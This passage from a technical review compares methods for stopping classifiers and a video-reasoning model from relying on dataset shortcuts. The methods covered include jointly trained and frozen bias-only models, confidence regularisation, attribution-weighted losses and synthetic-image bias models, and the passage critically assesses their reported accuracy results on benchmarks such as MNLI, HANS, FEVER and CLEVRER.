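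If the large model is flexible enough, this loss has the same optimum as training against a frozen model. The large model can compensate for whatever the small model predicts, so the ensemble can always match the true probabilities. Only the second term then depends on the small model, and for any w above zero, it is lowest when the small model predicts exactly as it would if trained alone. Joint training can therefore spare valid strategies only if training stops before this optimum, the large model is too limited to reach it, or something else constrains the two models.

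Clark and colleagues add such a constraint to make the models conditionally independent given the label. Each training step has four parts:

1. Each network turns every input in the batch into a short list of features, one per label.
2. A solver fits a simple linear classifier to each network's features separately, so that each classifier predicts the label as well as it can alone.
3. The ensemble multiplies the two classifiers' predictions, correcting for the class prior, and the loss above scores the result.
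4. The gradient updates both networks, taking into account how the fitted classifiers would change if the features changed.

Suppose two labels are equally common and some cue makes the first one 80% likely. If both networks pass the cue to their classifiers, each classifier gives that label 80%, and their normalised product gives it 94%. This is too high, so the loss falls if one network drops the cue. The procedure is a *two-level optimisation*, because fitting the classifiers is an optimisation problem inside the training of the networks. Training took about 1.3 times as long with this procedure for BERT and LXMERT, and twice as long for ResNet-18.

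Refitting the classifiers also guards against reversed shortcuts. In a plain product, the large model can give the right label a low probability if the small model compensates. With refitting, the large model's final classifier has to predict the label by itself, so it shouldn't do worse than chance on the training data. The effect is similar to retraining the last layer at every step.

The table gives the percent accuracy of ordinary training, the joint ensemble without the constraint, and the full method. The animal photographs are those in which fewer than 5% of patches indicate the right group.

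| Test | Shifted: ordinary | Shifted: no constraint | Shifted: full method | In-distribution: ordinary | In-distribution: no constraint | In-distribution: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Background | 67.76 | 78.75 | 81.21 | 95.46 | 94.95 | 93.92 |
| MNIST Patch | 58.53 | 69.40 | 74.34 | 90.34 | 85.53 | 86.70 |
| MNIST Split | 88.77 | 91.29 | 92.36 | 94.72 | 93.94 | 93.69 |
| MNLI Hard | 75.62 | 77.24 | 77.58 | 84.28 | 83.38 | 83.28 |
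| HANS | 61.04 | 64.25 | 64.43 | 84.28 | 83.38 | 83.28 |
| Animal photographs | 78.42 | 80.97 | 80.01 | 90.70 | 89.83 | 90.05 |

On all six tests, the joint ensemble without the constraint achieves at least two thirds of the full method's gain. On the animal photographs, the constraint slightly lowers accuracy. Clark and colleagues think this is because the network classifies nearly every training image correctly, which makes the fitted classifiers badly behaved.

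VQA-CP is the exception. In the earlier results, the large model trained without the constraint did far worse than a model trained the ordinary way, and adding the constraint raised its test accuracy by 29 points. Joint training can therefore also greatly reduce accuracy, and the constraint helped most where the reduction was largest.

These scores don't prove that the large model kept its valid strategies while losing the shortcut. Clark and colleagues suggest that their method may remove the shortcut only partly, which would also explain the small in-distribution losses. The results on digit images support this. On Background, the difference between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 28 points after ordinary training, 13 with the full method and 7 with a frozen model built by hand. A large model that keeps part of the shortcut might keep valid strategies only because the method removes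 less of everything.

### Is freezing the problem?

The small models that gave poor results when frozen gave useful results when trained jointly with the large model. But joint training both lets the small model adapt to the large one and puts less pressure on it to solve the task alone.

The amount of pressure matters a great deal even when both models are learning. In the VQA-CP comparison described earlier, halving w in the unconstrained ensemble raised the large model's accuracy by 18 points on the test set and 17 points in-distribution. On the digits, by contrast, the full method did slightly better with w between 0.5 and 1.0. The small model there has no convolutional layer, so it may learn less of what makes a digit recognisable however strong the pressure.

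Joint training still failed when Clark and colleagues used two copies of the large model, which suggests that the two models must differ in ability for it to work.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also train both models at once, but the ensemble's loss updates only the main model. The bias-only model learns only from its own loss, so it ends up much like a model trained in advance and frozen. The main difference is early in training, when the bias-only model is still close to guessing and the main model receives nearly ordinary training.

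A product of experts trained jointly with its bias-only model raised HANS accuracy from 61.9% to 66.3% and lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.3 points. In 2019, Clark and colleagues used a frozen bias-only model and gained 5.5 points on HANS but lost 1.3 on MNLI. The two bias-only models used different features, so the smaller changes under joint training may be unrelated to freezing. When Modarressi and colleagues reran the joint method, HANS accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, less than the variation between runs. On the balanced FEVER test, they confirmed a large gain, from 56.5% to 64.3%.

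The rerun also casts doubt on the claim that this gain on FEVER came without a loss of in-distribution accuracy. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report 86.46%, slightly higher than with ordinary training. Sanh and colleagues quote the same result as 84.46%, and the rerun gave 84.43%, so the original figure may contain a typing error.

A weaker main model lost much more accuracy. On SNLI, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained both BERT and InferSent, an older sentence encoder, with a hypothesis-only model. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 90.1%, while InferSent's fell from 84.2% to 80.4%. On MNLI's mismatched set, BERT gained 0.3 points and InferSent lost 4.1. The bias-only model read only the hypothesis in both cases, so the damage depends partly on how much more the main model can learn than the bias-only model. But InferSent also gained more on the Hard sets, so part of its loss may come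 from relying more on the shortcut.

To check whether their models had lost the ability to handle other kinds of inference, they also trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on ten datasets with different shortcuts. The product of experts beat ordinary training on all ten, by 0.2 to 3.8 points, but they tuned the bias-only model's influence separately for each dataset. The result therefore shows that some strength of debiasing does no harm on each dataset, but not that full strength would be harmless.

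A more direct test of freezing would be to freeze the small model from a successful joint run and train a new large model against it. If the new model did well, the failed runs would be due to what the small model had learned rather than to freezing. Clark and colleagues don't report such a run.

### Weakening the bias-only model's influence

The simplest way to weaken the influence is to add the main model's ordinary cross-entropy to the ensemble's loss. Setting the gradient to zero gives the optimum for a mixture with weight a on the ordinary term:

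e(y | x) + a × p(y | x) = (1 + a) × P(y | x)

Here e is the ensemble's prediction, p the main model's and P the true probabilities. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which 80 of 100 similar pairs are entailments, 10 are neutral and 10 are contradictions, and the evidence for entailment is valid. It shows the calculated probability that the main model assigns to entailment at the optimum. The last two columns cover annealing (described earlier) and confidence regularisation (explained below), both of which Utama and colleagues proposed.

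| Frozen model's probability of entailment | Product of experts | With ordinary loss, a = 0.3 | With annealing to 0.8 | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 50% | 43% | 50% |
| 95% | 10% | 31% | 18% | 44% |

When the frozen model's probabilities are accurate, a small amount of ordinary loss is enough to move the main model from guessing to the right answer. When the frozen model is badly overconfident, the main model still gives slightly more probability to the other two labels. The mixture affects valid patterns and shortcuts in the same way, so if the 80% came from a shortcut, the main model would relearn just as much of it.

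When Sanh and colleagues trained a main model against a frozen TinyBERT, adding the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3 raised accuracy on MNLI by 2 points but lowered it by 15 points on the non-entailed half of HANS. Accuracy on the entailed half rose from 81.13% to 94.51%, so the average of the two halves fell only from 68.8% to 67.9%, still above the 62.4% from ordinary training. The main model predicted "entailment" more often but was almost as good as before at telling the two halves apart.

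The trade-off was worse on FEVER. Adding the ordinary loss recovered 3.3 of the 3.6 points lost in-distribution but lost 2.1 of the 4.8 points gained on the balanced test. On SQuAD, it improved both the ordinary and the adversarial scores. Sanh and colleagues don't report adding the ordinary loss in the MediumBERT run, where a recovery would have been most informative.

*Annealing*, which gradually weakens the frozen model's probabilities during training, changes the optimum less than the mixed loss does, as the table shows. In Sanh and colleagues' results, annealing raised the score on the entailed half of HANS from 86.1% to 88.4% and lowered the score on the non-entailed half from 55.2% to 47.1%. The average of the two halves fell by about 3 points, slightly more than the overall scores given earlier, which may come from different runs.

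### Softening the labels with confidence regularisation

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues proposed a method that does not multiply the two models' predictions at all. Zhao and colleagues, who call it self-distillation, describe it as follows. A teacher model, trained in the ordinary way, predicts a probability t(k) for each label k. The method then softens these predictions according to b(y), the bias-only model's probability for the correct label y:

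s(k) ∝ t(k)^(1 − b(y))

The main model learns to match the softened predictions s. The teacher's predictions stay as they are when the bias-only model gives the correct label almost no probability, and become almost uniform when it gives that label nearly 100%.

The power is always between 0 and 1, so softening never changes which label the teacher ranks highest. Training therefore doesn't push the main model to answer against evidence the teacher used correctly, even when the bias-only model is strong or overconfident. This makes the method the most direct of these remedies against a reversed shortcut. The method also keeps the teacher's mistakes, but with less confidence, so other evidence can outweigh them more easily on new data.

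Zhao and colleagues compared it with several alternatives. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three runs.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Balanced FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8 | 63.1 | 86.1 | 58.3 |
| Reweighting | 83.9 | 65.1 | 85.2 | 58.9 |
| Product of experts, simple bias-only model | 83.5 | 67.1 | 86.3 | 59.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7 | 70.5 | 85.1 | 55.7 |
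| Product of experts, bias-only model sizes chosen per shortcut | 81.5 | 70.6 | 93.3 | 69.1 |

Confidence regularisation raised the HANS score by 7.5 points without lowering accuracy on MNLI. On FEVER, it did worse than ordinary training on both tests. Keeping the teacher's ranking protects valid strategies, but apparently it doesn't guarantee that the main model will stop using a shortcut. These comparisons all use simple or narrow bias-only models, so they don't test whether the method would work with a frozen model as strong as MediumBERT.

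### Comparing which words the models use

The remedies so far weaken the bias-only model's influence without asking how the main model solves an example. Modarressi and colleagues tried to restore the ordinary loss only where the two models reach the right answer in different ways. For each input word, they compute an *attribution score*, which estimates how strongly the word affects a model's prediction. They then measure the similarity of the two models' lists of scores, ρ, from 0 to 1, and use the loss

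loss = ρ* × (product-of-experts loss) + α × (1 − ρ*) × (ordinary loss)

with ρ* = ρ^(e(y)^β), where e(y) is the ensemble's probability for the correct label, and α and β are settings.

Suppose ρ is 0.3, meaning the models rely on rather different words, and α and β are both 1. If the ensemble gives the correct label a probability of 95%, ρ* is 0.32, and most of the weight goes to the ordinary loss. If it gives the correct label 5%, ρ* is 0.94, and almost all of the weight goes to the product-of-experts loss. The main model therefore regains its training signal on examples that both models get right by relying on different words.

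If losing signal on such examples harms the main model, this targeted version should do better than adding the ordinary loss everywhere. Against a frozen TinyBERT, it scored 82.8% on MNLI and 68.1% on HANS. In the same paper's reruns, the plain product of experts scored 81.1% and 68.0%, and the version with a fixed amount of ordinary loss scored 83.3% and 66.6%. Targeting thus recovered 1.7 points on MNLI over the plain product of experts without lowering its HANS score. Compared with the fixed mixture, it gained 1.5 points on HANS but lost 0.5 on MNLI.

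The comparison on FEVER is cleaner because Modarressi and colleagues kept the same bias-only model and removed only the attribution scores. Accuracy on the balanced test fell from 67.0% to 65.2%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points over six runs, while in-distribution accuracy rose from 85.5% to 86.1%. The drop on the balanced test is in the expected direction, but the fixed mixture already provides most of the benefit.

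### Choosing a bias-only model for each shortcut

Zhao and colleagues kept the product of experts at full strength and tried to choose a better bias-only model. For each known shortcut, they picked whichever of the differently sized bias-only models described earlier gave the main model the highest accuracy on exceptions to that shortcut.

No single size of bias-only model was best for every shortcut. BERT-tiny was best for word overlap, and the slightly larger BERT-mini was best for hypotheses that are an unbroken run of words from the premise. Logistic regression on simple features was best for negation. On FEVER, a full-size BERT was best for shortcuts in the claim, and BERT-tiny was best for shortcuts in the evidence. These results count against the rule that a smaller bias-only model is always safer.

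On MNLI, combining the chosen models (last row of the table above) gained 3.5 points on HANS compared with a simple bias-only model, but lost 2.1 points in-distribution. Confidence regularisation reached the same HANS score without that loss.

The result on FEVER is much better but hard to interpret. Accuracy rose by 11 points on the balanced test and by 7 on in-distribution data. Removing a shortcut should not raise accuracy on data where the shortcut works, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain the in-distribution gain. Until someone repeats this result, it is weak evidence that choosing the right size preserves valid strategies. The selection also requires labelled exceptions to each shortcut, so it works only for shortcuts researchers already know about.

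The choice of shortcuts also matters. HANS accuracy fell from 63.1% to 59.9% when the classifier was trained against a BERT-tiny negation model alone, although HANS does not test negation.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got better results by combining two narrow models of known shortcuts. Training BERT against a hypothesis-only model and an overlap model together gave 78.6% on MNLI's Hard examples and 68.0% on HANS, up from 77.6% and 61.9%. Accuracy on MNLI's mismatched set barely changed (84.5% to 84.4%). The two bias-only models had little in common, so training against both was unlikely to remove the same shortcut twice.

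### Training the bias-only model on synthetic images

A bias-only model can also learn more than the shortcut by memorising the training images that are exceptions to it. In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) avoid this by training the bias-only model only on generated images, 1,000 per class. The images come from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on the biased dataset. Most landbirds in the dataset appear on land, for instance, so most generated landbirds do too.

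They use this model in two ways, neither of which is a product of experts. One treats training images that the frozen bias-only model gets badly wrong as exceptions, then trains the main model with *group DRO*, a method that gives more weight to whichever group of examples has the highest loss. The other weights each real training image by

weight = (bias-only loss) / (bias-only loss + main model's loss)

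The weighting comes from an earlier method, Learning from Failure, which trains its biased model on the real images. Comparing the two methods therefore comes close to testing the effect of the synthetic data. The table gives accuracy in percent on three image datasets: the worst group for Waterbirds, the exceptions for BFFHQ (faces labelled young or old, with gender as the shortcut) and the whole test set for BAR (photographs of actions, with the setting as the shortcut).

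| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Same weighting, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 78.0 | 91.6 |
| BFFHQ | 60.1 | 63.0 | 70.9 |
| BAR | 51.9 | 63.0 | 72.8 |

These gains support the idea that memorised exceptions make a bias-only model less useful. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Learning from Failure trains its two models together and uses a different loss for the biased one. The synthetic images also still contain valid features. A generated landbird looks like a bird, so the bias-only model could learn to recognise both birds and backgrounds.

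Ciranni and colleagues checked for this kind of harm by applying the group DRO version to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs without a strong known shortcut. A bias-only model trained on such data probably learns mostly valid features, so a method that removed them should do badly. Accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training. This is the right kind of test, and few researchers in this field report one. But group DRO only changes how much each example counts. A product of experts, which divides out the bias-only model's predictions, might still fail the same test.

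### A frozen bias policy for video reasoning

*Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to a language model that answers questions about videos. It studies CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects. Some questions ask what would happen if a particular object were removed. In 74% of these training questions, removing the object makes no difference, so the model can answer by describing what it sees. Wu and colleagues call these questions *observational*. They call the others *inferential*, because the model has to work out a sequence of events that never appears in the video.

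A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on inferential questions fell from 73.9% to 63.1% after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The drop is a direct measurement of lost valid ability, and it came from ordinary training on data full of shortcuts, before any debiasing.

Their remedy starts by training a *bias policy*, a copy of the model that practises only on observational questions. They freeze it and train the main model to maximise

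expected reward + β × KL(main model ‖ bias policy)

*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the second term encourages the main model to answer differently from the bias policy. This is riskier for valid strategies than a product of experts, where the gradient from each example always favours that example's correct label. The second term pushes the main model away from whatever the bias policy would write, including correct answers, and only the reward counteracts this.

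The table gives accuracy in percent on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions and on MMVU, a more general test of video understanding.

| Training | CLEVRER | MMVU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.9 | 52.0 |
| Away from the bias policy, β = 0.001 | 72.8 | 55.5 |
| Away from the bias policy, β = 0.01 | 79.1 | 56.8 |
| Away from the bias policy, β = 0.1 | 62.2 | 58.4 |
| Towards the bias policy | 74.3 | 52.6 |
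| Away from the original model | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Away from VideoRFT-3B, another trained model | 75.4 | 53.1 |

The best setting beat ordinary GRPO by 14 points on CLEVRER. But pulling the main model towards the bias policy also gained 9 points, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on avoiding the shortcut. Ordinary GRPO keeps the model close to its starting point, and removing that restraint may account for part of the gain. The ablations don't include a run with β set to zero, which would show how much. On MMVU, pushing away from the bias policy was the only change that helped by more than about a point, which is better evidence for the method.

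Wu and colleagues think the drop at β = 0.1 happened because too strong a push makes the model unlearn useful knowledge, such as how collisions work, along with the shortcuts. Clark and colleagues explained their failed runs the same way. Yet the same setting gave the highest score on MMVU, so any loss must have been specific to CLEVRER. The main model may also have stopped describing the original video even when that gives the right answer, which would lower its score on observational questions without harming its reasoning. Observational questions make up about 90% of the validation questions that Wu and colleagues classified as either observational or inferential. Separate scores for the two types at β = 0.1 would distinguish these explanations, but Wu and colleagues report only one CLEVRER score per setting in their comparison of settings.
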